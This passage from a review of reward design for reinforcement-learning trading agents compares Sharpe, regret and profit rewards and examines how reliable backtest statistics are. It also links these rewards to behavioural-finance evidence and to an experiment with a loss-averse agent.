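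Hêche and colleagues therefore suggest that the Sharpe ratio normalises rewards here, bringing those from different periods to a similar scale. Suppose the gas price doesn't move for nine days and then rises by 5 euros. The standard deviation of the ten changes is 1.5 euros, so an agent holding one contract earns a reward of 3.3. If the price had risen by 50 euros instead, the standard deviation would have been 15 euros and the reward would still have been 3.3.

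Rescaling matters because a deep Q-network usually learns by reducing the squared error of its predictions. An error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, so a few weeks of crisis could outweigh years of ordinary trading. Rescaling by the average and standard deviation of a ten-day window adapts to each period, whereas using a single average and standard deviation for the whole data set would leave the crisis weeks just as large relative to the rest.

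The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly by comparing this reward with other ways of rescaling profit, such as capping extreme values. Bertašius's three profit rewards offer some indirect support for the idea that scale matters. They are almost the same, except that the percentage and logarithmic versions are roughly 10,000 times smaller than the version in money, because the account started at 10,000. Learning was smoothest with the version in money.

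To make their agents cautious, Hêche and colleagues had to change what the agents maximised. Some of their algorithms estimate the range of possible total rewards, so an agent can choose the action with the best average over its worst outcomes. With the reward unchanged, restricting one such algorithm to the worst 30% of outcomes reduced its share of risky days from 61% to 13% and its average profit from 666 to 266.

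### Differential Sharpe against regret

In *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025) compared the differential Sharpe ratio with two newer rewards. They trained 20 agents on each reward using the PPO algorithm, with trading costs of 0.25%. The agents started from a conventional portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and could move money towards stocks or government bonds every two trading days.

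One of the new rewards penalises drawdown. The other is based on regret, and equals the agent's average return over the next 14 trading days minus the average return of an oracle that can see those days in advance. The oracle chooses the allocation with the best Sharpe ratio after a penalty for trading. The table gives the annual return in each test period, followed by the Sharpe ratio.

| Reward | 2015–2019 | 2020–2021 | 2022–2023 |
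|---|---|---|---|
| Differential Sharpe | 5.3%, 0.87 | 9.3%, 0.88 | −2.4%, −0.18 |
| Drawdown penalty | 4.1%, 0.92 | 7.2%, 0.83 | −3.8%, −0.37 |
| Regret | 6.4%, 0.86 | 12.8%, 0.84 | −0.7%, −0.01 |
| No agent (fixed 60/40 portfolio) | 5.6%, 0.80 | 10.5%, 0.87 | −2.6%, −0.18 |

The regret reward produced the highest return in all three periods, while the differential Sharpe ratio reward produced a very slightly higher Sharpe ratio than regret in two of them. Regret also had the deepest drawdown in 2020–2021, at 26.6%, compared with 17.8% for the differential Sharpe ratio.

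This is roughly as expected, because the regret reward is close to a profit reward. The agent's latest choice has almost no effect on the oracle's return, so subtracting that return changes the reward for every choice by about the same amount. The agent can influence its own average return over the next 14 days, but that average doesn't penalise risk. The Sharpe ratio affects only the oracle's choice. When Karzanov and colleagues instead rewarded the difference between the two Sharpe ratios, the agent failed to learn a useful policy for new data.

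They also tried the agent's current return as the reward. That agent overfitted to its training data and didn't find a profitable strategy for later periods. The two rewards imply very similar preferences, but the regret reward may have worked better because an average over 14 days is less noisy than the return from a single step.

The regret reward accounts for trading costs through the oracle. Karzanov and colleagues suggest that the other two rewards may have had lower returns because they don't account for these costs. A fairer comparison would use an agent trained on the differential Sharpe ratio of returns after costs.

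### Tests without a second reward

Sood and colleagues report one of the strongest results for the differential Sharpe ratio, but they compare it with another method rather than another reward. Their agents divided money among the 11 sector indices of the S&P 500 and cash in ten one-year tests from 2012 to 2021, with five seeds per year and no trading costs. The other method was mean-variance optimisation, the standard technique of portfolio theory, which used the previous 60 days of prices to calculate the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio.

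The agents had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.17, against 0.68 for mean-variance optimisation, and an annual return of 12.1% against 6.5%. They also changed their portfolios less, so realistic trading costs would probably have widened the gap. The largest drawdown was almost the same for both, at 33%.

Sood and colleagues gave both methods the same goal, which makes the comparison fairer but means it can't show whether the goal was a good one. Mean-variance optimisation was also a rather weak alternative, because every day it relied on return estimates from 60 days of data, while the agents had learned from five years. If a sector's volatility is 16% a year, 60 days of data give an estimate of its annual return with a standard error of about 33 percentage points. Over the same decade the S&P 500 rose by about 14% a year before dividends, more than either method earned.

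Proposals for composite rewards often have even less support. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025) combine four terms: annual return, a penalty for losses, performance relative to a benchmark, and return per unit of market risk. They tested an agent trained on this reward, using the PPO algorithm and a cost of 0.1% per trade, but never trained the same agent on another reward.

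They compared their agent with other trading programs on a commercial platform. On Nvidia stock, the agent's profit peaked at 42%, against 38% for the other programs, and its maximum drawdown was 8%, against up to 15%. On Costco stock, its profit peaked at 22%, against 20%. An investor would have earned these peak profits only by selling at the right moment. The other programs may also have differed in their inputs, algorithms and trading rules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

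The agent also earned 36.4% a year on the chipmaker Broadcom, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.04. Srivastava and colleagues compare this return with a historical average of 10% to 12% for the S&P 500, but a comparison with holding Broadcom would have been more informative. They mention trying different weights for the four terms, but they don't report the results or the number of random seeds.

### How much one price history can show

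Even a perfectly controlled comparison can give the wrong answer if the test is too short. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio is the typical distance between the measured ratio and the true one. Andrew Lo published a simple formula for it in 2002, for returns that are independent and follow a normal distribution:

standard error = √[(1 + S²/2) / n]

where S is the Sharpe ratio per period and n is the number of periods. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is about 0.063 per day. With 252 daily returns, the standard error is also about 0.063 per day, or 1.0 after conversion to a yearly figure. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −1 to 3. A strategy with no skill at all would produce a ratio of 1 or more in about one year out of six.

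More frequent data doesn't make the estimate of a yearly Sharpe ratio much more precise. A year of 15-minute prices provides about 25,000 returns, compared with 252 from daily prices, but the Sharpe ratio per period shrinks along with its standard error, so the uncertainty of the yearly figure stays about the same. That uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of years of data and is inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

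| Study | Length of test | Approximate standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Steinmeister | 27.5 years | 0.2 |
| Moody and Saffell | 25 years | 0.2 |
| Sood and colleagues | 10 years | 0.3 |
| Karzanov and colleagues | 5, 2 and 2 years | 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 |
| Bertašius | about 1 year | 1.0 |

Two policies tested on the same prices are exposed to some of the same random price moves, which makes the difference between their annualized Sharpe ratios easier to measure. If ρ is the correlation between their returns, the standard error of that difference is roughly √[2(1 − ρ) / years]. For a one-year test, this is 1.4 if the returns are uncorrelated and 0.45 if the correlation is 0.9.

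In Bertašius's test, the profit agent led the Sortino-adjusted agent by 0.84. The profit agent bought and sold short about equally often, while the other agent mostly bought, so the correlation between their returns was probably not very high. If it was 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.0, and the lead could easily be due to chance. In the study by Karzanov and colleagues, the gaps of 0.01 and 0.03 between the differential Sharpe ratio and regret are far too small to show that either reward is better.

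The spread across seeds can be very misleading because it measures only how much the result depends on randomness in training. Bertašius's five agents all traded through the same year, and more seeds would not test them in another year. Treating the five seeds as independent tests would give a standard error of 0.08 for the lead of 0.84, making the lead look overwhelming. Steinmeister's 30 return agents learned nearly the same policy, so their agreement is closer to one result than to 30.

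Artificial prices solve this problem because a researcher can generate enough histories to detect even a small difference between rewards. But the result applies to real trading only if real prices behave like the artificial ones, which is hard to check for the same reason that real backtests are inconclusive.

Testing in several periods or markets also helps. The regret reward had a higher return than the differential Sharpe ratio in all three periods. This is only mild evidence that the regret reward is better, because if the two were equally good, one of them would still have the higher return in all three periods a quarter of the time.

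### Choosing the best model on the test data

If researchers try many models and report the best one, its measured Sharpe ratio is also too high on average. Suppose each model has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and a one-year test measures it with a standard error of 1. The best of five independent models will have a measured ratio of about 1.16 on average, and the best of 50 about 2.25.

Bertašius seems to have selected models in this way. The thesis describes saving a model after each of the 50 training episodes, testing each one, and analysing the best further. It mentions no separate data for choosing the best. Successive models resemble each other, so the 50 models are equivalent to far fewer than 50 independent attempts. But even if they were equivalent to only five, the best would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 without any skill, slightly above the profit agents' average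 of 1.14.

This selection can also distort the ranking of rewards. When a reward makes performance vary more between episodes, the best of the 50 models is further above the average. Bertašius notes that performance varied more with profit rewards than with risk-adjusted ones, so choosing the best episode probably favoured profit rewards.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing models on one period and testing them on a later one. Steinmeister, Sood and colleagues, and Karzanov and colleagues all kept a separate validation period. Among Steinmeister's agents trained on the downside deviation ratio, final wealth in validation had a correlation of about 0.92 with final wealth in the test, so researchers could have used the validation results to identify the poor agents before testing.

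When selection has already happened, the deflated Sharpe ratio can correct for it. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed this statistic in 2014. It first estimates the highest Sharpe ratio one would expect from N attempts without skill:

S₀ = σ × [(1 − g) × z(1 − 1/N) + g × z(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across attempts, g is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable is below with probability p. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the true ratio is higher than S₀. The full version also accounts for skewed returns and unusually frequent extreme values, both of which can increase the standard error.

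A strategy might have a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.14 over one year, with a standard error of 1 and a standard deviation across attempts (σ) of 1. If there was only one attempt, the confidence that the true ratio is above zero is 87%. With five attempts the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.48, and with 50 it is about 0.13. Analysts usually want at least 0.95.

The calculation requires a count of all attempts, including the ones that failed, which papers rarely give. Trying different weights in a composite reward increases that count especially quickly. Four weights that add up to 1, in steps of 0.1, have 286 combinations. Even if none of them produced any skill, the best result would be expected to be almost 2.9 standard errors above zero.

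### Evidence from live trading

None of these studies traded with real money, so there is no live evidence that one reward does better than another. Bertašius lists real-time trading with simulated money as future work.

Saffell backtested a system that traded the British pound against the US dollar every half hour, using data from 1996. Trained on the downside deviation ratio, it earned 15% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 2.3 over about six months, after paying the gap between buying and selling prices. Saffell gives several reasons why live results might be worse. The quotes were only indicative, so a real trader might not have been able to deal at those prices. The system may also have exploited small price patterns that disappear in practice, and the backtest assumed normal trading conditions at all hours of the working week. Saffell concludes that an accurate test would require live trading.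 The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over six months is about 1.4, so even the backtest result is compatible with a true ratio of zero.

Live trading would reveal the actual costs and any effect of the agent's orders on prices. It would also prevent researchers from choosing a model after seeing the test data, provided they fixed their choice in advance. Researchers would still need a long record. If two agents' returns had a correlation of 0.9 and their true Sharpe ratios differed by 0.2, the agents would have to trade side by side for about 20 years before the expected gap reached two standard errors. Running both agents in many markets at once would shorten the wait, but not in proportion to the number of markets, because markets tend to rise and fall together.

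## What records and experiments show about real traders

To study how people trade, economists use brokerage records, which list what each investor bought and sold, and experiments in which people choose between gambles. Backtests don't show this behavior.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

In 1985, Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman named the "disposition effect", investors' tendency to sell winning stocks too soon and hold losing ones too long. Ignatius (1999), in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, summarises the best-known test, published by Terrance Odean in 1998, which used the trades of 10,000 accounts at a US discount broker from 1987 to 1993.

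Counting sales alone would be misleading, because investors own more winners than losers in a rising market. For each day an investor sold a stock, Odean therefore sorted all the stocks in the account into gains and losses, measured from the average purchase price. Investors sold 14.8% of the gains they could have taken, but only 9.8% of the losses. In December they sold a larger share of their losses than of their gains, because selling losing stocks reduces their taxes. Over the following year, the winners that investors had sold outperformed the losers they had kept by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

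A profit reward gives an agent no reason to behave this way. If a stock now trades at 100 dollars, the future profit from holding it is the same whether the agent paid 80 dollars or 120. A Sharpe reward may depend on the portfolio's past returns, but not on what the agent paid for a particular stock.

This is true only if the reward counts gains and losses as prices move. One reward that Azhikodan and colleagues tried was the selling price minus the purchase price, which an agent receives only when it sells. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting 100 trading days to take a 20-dollar loss reduces its discounted value to 7.32 dollars. If prices are as likely to rise as to fall, the best policy is to sell a stock once it has gained enough and to hold losing stocks indefinitely. A designer could therefore create a disposition effect by accident.

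### Prospect theory

The usual explanation for the disposition effect is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. In prospect theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as the price they paid for a stock, whereas expected-utility theory normally assigns a utility to their total wealth.

The value function is S-shaped. Each additional dollar matters less the further it is from the reference point, and losses matter more than gains of the same size. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated it as

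v(gain of x) = x^0.88

v(loss of x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

Suppose an investor paid 100 dollars for a stock whose price will next rise or fall by 20 dollars with equal probability. The table shows the value of selling now and of holding for one more step.

| Current price | Sell now | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| 120 dollars | 14.0 | 12.8 |
| 80 dollars | −31.4 | −28.9 |

The investor sells the winner and keeps the loser, although holding has an expected profit of zero in both cases.

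The theory also includes probability weighting, which the table leaves out. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for gains, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%, and a 99% chance as about 91%. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning 1,000 dollars is then worth about 37 dollars to its owner, although it pays 10 dollars on average.

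An agent that maximises its average reward weights each outcome by how often it occurs, so neither a profit reward nor a Sharpe reward produces probability weighting. Rewarding log returns produces little loss aversion. For someone with 10,000 dollars, logarithmic utility gives a loss of 100 dollars only 1.01 times the weight of an equal gain. The Sharpe ratio treats equal deviations above and below the average return alike, even if one is a gain and the other a loss.

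Prospect theory may not be the right explanation for Odean's result. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, found a V-shaped pattern in which investors are more likely to sell a stock after a large gain or a large loss than after a small one, at least when they have held it only briefly. If investors particularly disliked selling at a loss, selling should jump as a stock moves from a loss to a gain, but they found little sign of this. The disposition effect can still appear on average if selling increases faster with the size of gains than with the size of losses.

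In his review of the evidence, *Disposition Effect*, Kaustia (2018) concludes that the effect is well established but its causes are not fully understood. It is stronger among households than among professionals, and investors can learn to avoid it. An agent with a fixed penalty for selling below the purchase price might therefore match Odean's averages without trading much like a person.

### How strong loss aversion is

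The figure of 2.25 was the median for 25 graduate students. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai, Ferdinand Vieider and Colin Camerer collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10.

Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart estimated a lower loss-aversion coefficient, 1.31, by fitting prospect theory to the individual choices in a smaller set of experiments. If we ignore the curvature of the value function, a person with a coefficient of 1.31 would accept an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 150, while a person with a coefficient of 1.96 would refuse it.

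The experimental design can also change the result. In 2015, Walasek and Stewart showed that loss aversion disappeared, or even reversed, when they changed the ranges of gains and losses that participants saw. In 2018, David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that the evidence doesn't support a general tendency for losses to matter more than gains. The average loss-aversion coefficient of about 2 is a reasonable starting point for a model of human traders, but it probably doesn't apply to every trader in every market.

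*Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* nevertheless weights losses about twice as heavily as gains in its reward. According to *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019), the brokerage firm Schwab also counted losses twice as heavily in part of its automated investment service.

### How often investors check their portfolios

Suppose someone weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains and is offered a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Without curvature or probability weighting, the bet has a value of 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 225 = −12.5, so the person refuses it. Two such bets judged one at a time have a total value of −25. But if the person looks only at the combined result, there is a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. The value is then +37.5, so the person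 accepts.

Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler called this combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation "myopic loss aversion" in 1995. They used it to explain why investors had required such high returns to hold stocks, which since 1926 had earned about 7% a year after inflation, compared with less than 1% for Treasury bills. Using Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, they calculated that stocks and bonds would be about equally attractive to investors who evaluated their portfolios roughly every 13 months. That interval is plausible, since many people review their finances once a year, but the result is only indirect evidence that investors think this way.

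Undiscounted profit rewards rule out this effect because they are additive. Twelve monthly profits have the same sum as the 252 daily profits from the same trades, so measuring profit more often doesn't change which policy is best. If a designer gives losses extra weight at each step, the agent's attitude to risk also depends on the length of a step.

Real investors vary how often they check their accounts. Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) studied daily logins to a large sample of retirement accounts and found that logins fell by 9.5% after market declines. People seem to look less often when they expect bad news, and a model with a fixed evaluation period would not capture this behavior.

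### Frequent trading and day trading

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The last column below shows what $10,000 would have become after six years at each rate.

| Group | Annual return | 10,000 dollars after six years |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 17.9% | 26,900 dollars |
| Average household | 16.4% | 24,900 dollars |
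| Households that traded most | 11.4% | 19,100 dollars |

The average household replaced 75% of its portfolio each year. Before costs, the most active households earned about as much as the least active, so their lower net returns came mainly from trading costs. Barber and Odean suggest that overconfidence explains the heavy trading. Gödker, Jin and Odean found in an experiment that people judge their investing ability by their realised gains and losses rather than by their whole portfolio's performance. Someone who sells winners and keeps losers will therefore see a record of successful sales and may trade even more.

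A profit reward that subtracts trading costs discourages overtrading but doesn't rule it out. Overconfidence is a mistaken belief about how much a trade will earn, and an agent rewarded only for profit can also overtrade if training leaves it with inaccurate estimates.

Day traders, who buy and sell within the same day, do even worse. *Day Trading for a Living?* (Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, 2019) followed everyone who began day trading Brazilian stock-index futures between 2013 and 2015, a total of 19,646 people according to LeCompte's *Day Trading a Bust?*. Only 1,551 persisted for more than 300 sessions, and 97% of them lost money. Just 1.1% earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage, and about 0.5% earned more than a bank teller, according to BloombergQuint's *Day Traders in Brazil Study Would’ve Done Better With 9-to-5 Job*.

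Chague and colleagues report in an earlier version of their paper that the most successful trader earned an average of $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560, which is a daily Sharpe ratio of about 0.12. If 1,551 people without skill each traded for 300 days with no trading costs, the best of them would be expected to have a ratio of about 0.19 by luck, so even this trader's record isn't good evidence of skill.

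People kept day trading despite losses on this scale. In *As pandemias de COVID-19 e de day trade no Brasil*, Chague and Giovannetti (2025) counted 968,512 people who day traded futures in Brazil between March 2020 and the end of 2023. Together they lost 9.9 billion reais before fees and taxes, or about 10,200 reais each. As a group, they lost money on 96.4% of days. No occupation made a profit on average, and doctors lost an average of 34,900 reais.

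An agent trained on profit would learn to stay out of this market if it were allowed to and couldn't find a profitable strategy. Théate and Ernst's agent doesn't have that option. The day traders may have been drawn by the excitement of trading or a very small chance of a fortune, and neither a profit reward nor a Sharpe reward includes those motives. But they may also have wanted only money and wrongly believed they could make it, especially as companies were heavily advertising courses that promised to teach them how.

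### Professionals who buy well and sell badly

*Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) examined 783 professionally managed portfolios averaging 573 million dollars in value. The data covered 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales between 2000 and 2016.

"Selling Fast and Buying Slow" compared each of the portfolio managers' decisions with a random one from the same portfolio. For a sale, the alternative was to sell another stock that the manager held and hadn't traded that day. This is a fairer test than comparing the stock with an index, because a manager who needs cash can sell only what is in the portfolio. The stocks managers bought did more than one percentage point a year better than random purchases of stocks they already held. The stocks they sold went on to do better than the random alternatives, so their choices of what to sell cost them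 about 0.8 percentage points a year.

The managers sold their best and worst performers at rates more than 50% higher than stocks that had done only slightly well or badly. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues attribute this pattern to limited attention. It differs from the disposition effect, in which investors hold on to their losers. One manager told them, "Selling is simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea."

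They tested this explanation using days when companies announced their earnings, since managers were likely to be paying attention to those companies' stocks then. Sales on those days beat random selling and did better than sales on other days by more than 1.5 percentage points a year. Purchases were about equally good on both kinds of day. This suggests that the managers could sell well but usually didn't try hard enough.

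Profit and Sharpe rewards exclude this pattern because they count a dollar gained by selling well the same as a dollar gained by buying well. An agent also evaluates every available action at each step, so limited attention doesn't lead it to neglect sales. To imitate these managers, a designer would have to limit the information the agent uses when selling. Changing the reward wouldn't be enough, since the managers were presumably trying to earn high returns too.

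### Inferring a trader's objective

A researcher can try to infer traders' goals from their trades instead of guessing them. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two motives that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave for this approach in 2000. One was to model how people and animals learn, and the other was to give an artificial agent a reward that would let it perform a task successfully.

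An early method looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by some margin. A more common method today assumes that people usually choose well but make random errors, so the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If buying has a value of 2 and holding a value of 1, a trader would buy 73% of the time.

Much of the work in finance has used artificial traders. *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces* (2019) reviews earlier studies, including some that inferred rewards in simulated markets and others that estimated only a few parameters, such as risk aversion. *G-Learner and GIRL* (2020) presents a method for inferring the reward of a retirement saver or brokerage customer from their holdings, deposits and withdrawals. The method recovered the parameters of an artificial investor whose reward was already known.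 This test is necessary, but it doesn't show that real savers have a reward of the assumed form.

*Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) uses trading strategies as the experts for its agent to imitate. It weights each strategy in proportion to its Sharpe ratio and excludes those with negative ratios, so strategies with ratios of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.3 would get weights of 75%, 25% and 0%. A second neural network learns to distinguish the agent's trades from the combined experts' trades, and the agent earns a higher reward when its trades look more like theirs.

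After this first stage of training, Orra and colleagues retrained the agent on the period return after costs. Imitation gave it a better starting point, but they still chose the final objective themselves. The first stage also favoured strategies with a high Sharpe ratio, so it could not show whether people care about that ratio.

*Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) has a goal closer to describing people. It proposes simulated traders that learn partly by copying recorded decisions and partly by inferring the reward behind them. The method has not yet been calibrated on real traders' records, so its target of predicting more than 65% of decisions to buy, sell or hold is only illustrative.

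### Learning a client's attitude to risk

Robo-advisers, automated services that manage clients' investments, have a reason to infer preferences because answers to the questionnaires they usually use can be unreliable. Alsabah and colleagues cite an experiment in which six standard questionnaires gave poorly correlated measures of the same investor's risk tolerance. They also cite evidence that people accept more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones.

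The proposed robo-adviser estimates a client's risk aversion from the client's portfolio choices. In some months it asks the client how much to put into stocks, and in the others it decides using its current estimate. Asking is assumed to cost 0.08% of the portfolio, the value of one hour of a typical client's time. The robo-adviser makes separate estimates for markets with low, medium and high volatility, because clients tend to accept more risk after good results.

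In the simulations, clients' risk aversion ranged from 2.2 to 8.3, and a client's choice in any one month could reflect a value up to 3 points above or below the true one. The robo-adviser averaged these values. After 12 choices in one type of market, the standard error of the average would be about 0.5. For a client with a true value of 4 in the medium-volatility market, an error of that size changes the recommended share of stocks from 53% to either 47% or 60%.

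The simulated robo-adviser did better than clients who invested alone, even when choosing a portfolio cost them nothing, because it removed their random errors. This result depends on clients being right on average. If a client always put too little into stocks because they overestimated the risk of a crash, the robo-adviser would treat that mistake as a preference and repeat it.

Wang and Yu (2021), in *Robo-Advising*, similarly assumed that an investor's past holdings were close to the best possible balance of return and variance. Their method uses those holdings to infer the investor's risk tolerance and expected returns. They worked at the investment company Vanguard, but disclosure rules prevented them from using its clients' data, so they used the S&P 500 instead, treating it as the portfolio of a rational market as a whole. Their trading agent outperformed the index from April 2016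 to February 2021, but this doesn't show whether the method correctly infers individual clients' risk tolerance and expected returns.

Risk tolerance and beliefs are hard to separate even for a perfectly rational investor. With one risky asset and no limits on the holding, the best share in the kind of model Wang and Yu use is

share = risk tolerance × expected return ÷ variance

Suppose a client puts 60% into stocks with a variance of 0.04. Risk tolerance times expected return must then equal 0.024. A client who expects a return of 6% and has a risk tolerance of 0.4 would choose this holding, and so would one who expects 3% and has a risk tolerance of 0.8. An adviser who knows that the true expected return is 6% should recommend 60% in stocks to the first client and 120% to the second.

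### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem holds more generally. The paper describes a person by a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

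An investor who refuses to sell a falling stock might want only money and wrongly expect the price to recover. Or the investor might expect no recovery but hate to admit a loss, or even want to lose money but be bad at choosing trades that do so. All three explanations can fit the same trades. More data of the same kind won't distinguish them, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

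Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description does not rule out the strange ones, because some of the simplest are absurd. In one, the person has no preferences and just follows a fixed rule. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, which makes every mistake perfectly rational. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a description about as simple as the original, but with the opposite goals.

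Assuming that errors are random narrows the possible explanations for a trader's behavior, but it gives wrong answers when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If Odean's investors held losing stocks because they wrongly expected a recovery, a researcher who allowed only for random errors would conclude that they liked holding losing stocks.

The observer therefore needs assumptions that don't come from the behaviour itself. It's safe to assume, for example, that a pension fund's manager wants higher returns. Given that assumption, the earnings-day results are good evidence that the managers' usual selling was a mistake, since they did better when they paid attention. For a private investor who enjoys trading, it's much less clear which losses are mistakes and which the investor accepts for the enjoyment.

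### Whether a trading system should share human biases

A fund would object to building the habits described above into a reward because they mostly lose money. The agent also doesn't need explicit information about other people's biases, because historical prices already contain their effects. Kaustia, for example, links the disposition effect to momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well. An agent could learn to profit from momentum without any information about its cause.

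The objection is largely right for a fund that trades its own money. Removing biases can help individual investors too. Alsabah and colleagues cite a study by D'Acunto and colleagues in which investors who adopted a robo-adviser diversified more and showed less of the disposition effect. Copying those investors' earlier trades would have preserved the habits the robo-adviser reduced.

The objection doesn't apply when an agent is meant to represent real traders. A regulator might want to know how day traders would respond to a new limit on borrowing. A well-trained agent that maximizes profit wouldn't trade if it had no profitable strategy, so a model based on it would imply that hardly any of Brazil's 968,512 day traders would have traded at all. The regulator needs a model that includes their mistakes. Whether the model attributes those mistakes to preferences or beliefs may not matter while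 conditions stay the same, but it matters when conditions change. For example, a warning about typical losses might deter people who overestimate their chances but have little effect on people who trade for excitement.

The objection also fails when clients abandon a strategy after a large drawdown. Suppose strategy A turns 100 dollars into 259 over ten years, an average of 10% a year, but loses 40% at the start. Strategy B earns a steady 7% a year and ends with 197 dollars. Clients who leave A at its lowest point and keep their money in cash end with 60 dollars. If more than about 31% of clients would do this, B leaves clients with more money on average than A.

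The fund can account for this without giving the agent a human attitude to losses, by keeping profit as the reward and simulating a client who closes the account if the drawdown passes a certain level. The agent then learns to avoid large drawdowns because a closed account earns no further profit. Its state has to include the current drawdown, which shows how close the client is to leaving. Orra and colleagues use a more direct method, a separate rule that changes any trade expected to bring the portfolio too close to a drawdown limit.

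Either method requires an estimate of when clients would leave. Questionnaires are a poor guide, because imagining a 30% loss doesn't feel the same as having just suffered one. Records of withdrawals after past losses would be more reliable, although they would mix clients who panicked with clients who needed the money.

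## Agents given loss aversion or overconfidence

A few researchers have built human biases into trading agents. Some want a realistic model of a trader, and others hope a bias such as loss aversion will make an agent trade better. Liu He had both aims in *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making*, expecting a biased agent to trade more like a human and to earn better risk-adjusted returns than an unbiased one. The results were inconclusive or negative, but the experiment could not have given a clear answer.

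### A loss multiplier on a random walk

The agent uses tabular Q-learning, which stores its estimates of Q(s, a) in a table instead of a neural network. Its state is the current price, sorted into 5, 10, 15 or 20 equal ranges, and it can buy, sell or hold. The basic reward is the change in portfolio value. To add loss aversion, Liu He multiplies every negative reward by λ, set to 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3. With λ = 2, a $5 gain gives a reward of 5 and a $5 loss gives a reward of −10.

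Overconfidence works through exploration, the share of the time that the agent tries a random action instead of the one it currently rates best:

exploration rate = ε₀ × exp(−β × average recent reward)

where ε₀ is the normal rate, β sets the strength of the effect, and a negative average counts as zero. If ε₀ is 0.1 and β is 1, an average recent reward of 2 dollars cuts exploration from 10% to about 1.4%.

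All the agents traded on one artificial series of 200 daily prices. It starts at 100 dollars, and each day's change is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The abstract mentions real-world trading environments, but the set-up describes only this series, and the conclusion lists real market data as future work.

No setting was consistently profitable. Multipliers of 1.5 and 2 did not reliably improve on the baseline of 1, and multipliers of 2.5 and 3 did worse. Changing the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 made no clear difference, and removing the option to hold had mixed effects.

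The paper shows no results for overconfidence, and its model of overconfidence as reduced exploration is doubtful. Overconfident people trade too much, as the paper explains, but an agent that explores less makes fewer random trades. Designers also usually switch exploration off after training, which would remove the bias once the agent starts real trading.

### Why the test could not answer its question

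On a random walk without drift, the expected next price change is zero whatever has happened before. If trading is free, every policy therefore has an expected profit of zero, with or without loss aversion, and any difference in profit between two agents is due to chance.

The multiplier does change which policy earns the highest reward. A price step with a standard deviation of 1 contributes an average of 0.40 dollars from its gains and −0.40 from its losses. With λ = 2, the expected reward for holding one share is

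0.40 − 2 × 0.40 = −0.40 per step

or about −79 over the whole series. Holding ten shares costs ten times as much, and holding none costs nothing. The best policy for every λ above 1 is therefore to stay out of the market. An agent that learned perfectly would make no profit, and its Sharpe ratio would be zero divided by zero.

One likely reason high multipliers did worse is the way the paper measures performance. It defines cumulative return as the sum of rₜ, the same symbol it uses for the reward. If the charts sum the rewards after multiplication, a higher λ gives a lower total for the same trades. Someone who held one share throughout would score about −159 on average with λ = 3, despite an expected profit of zero. When Liu He divided the rewards by the starting balance, the reported returns became stable and close to zero. This fits the same explanation, because dividing by a constant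 makes summed rewards much smaller but cannot change which policy is best.

The agent would have struggled to learn in any case, because its state leaves out how many shares it owns. If the price rises by $1, holding earns nothing for an agent with no shares and $10 for an agent with ten, yet both are in the same row of the table. The appendix proves that the algorithm converges, but only under conditions that the experiment did not meet. For example, the learning rate must shrink over time, but the baseline agents kept theirs at 0.1. Liu He suggests that biases may amplify instability in training. The unbiased agents were unstable too, and a fixed learning rate on random prices is enough to explain that.

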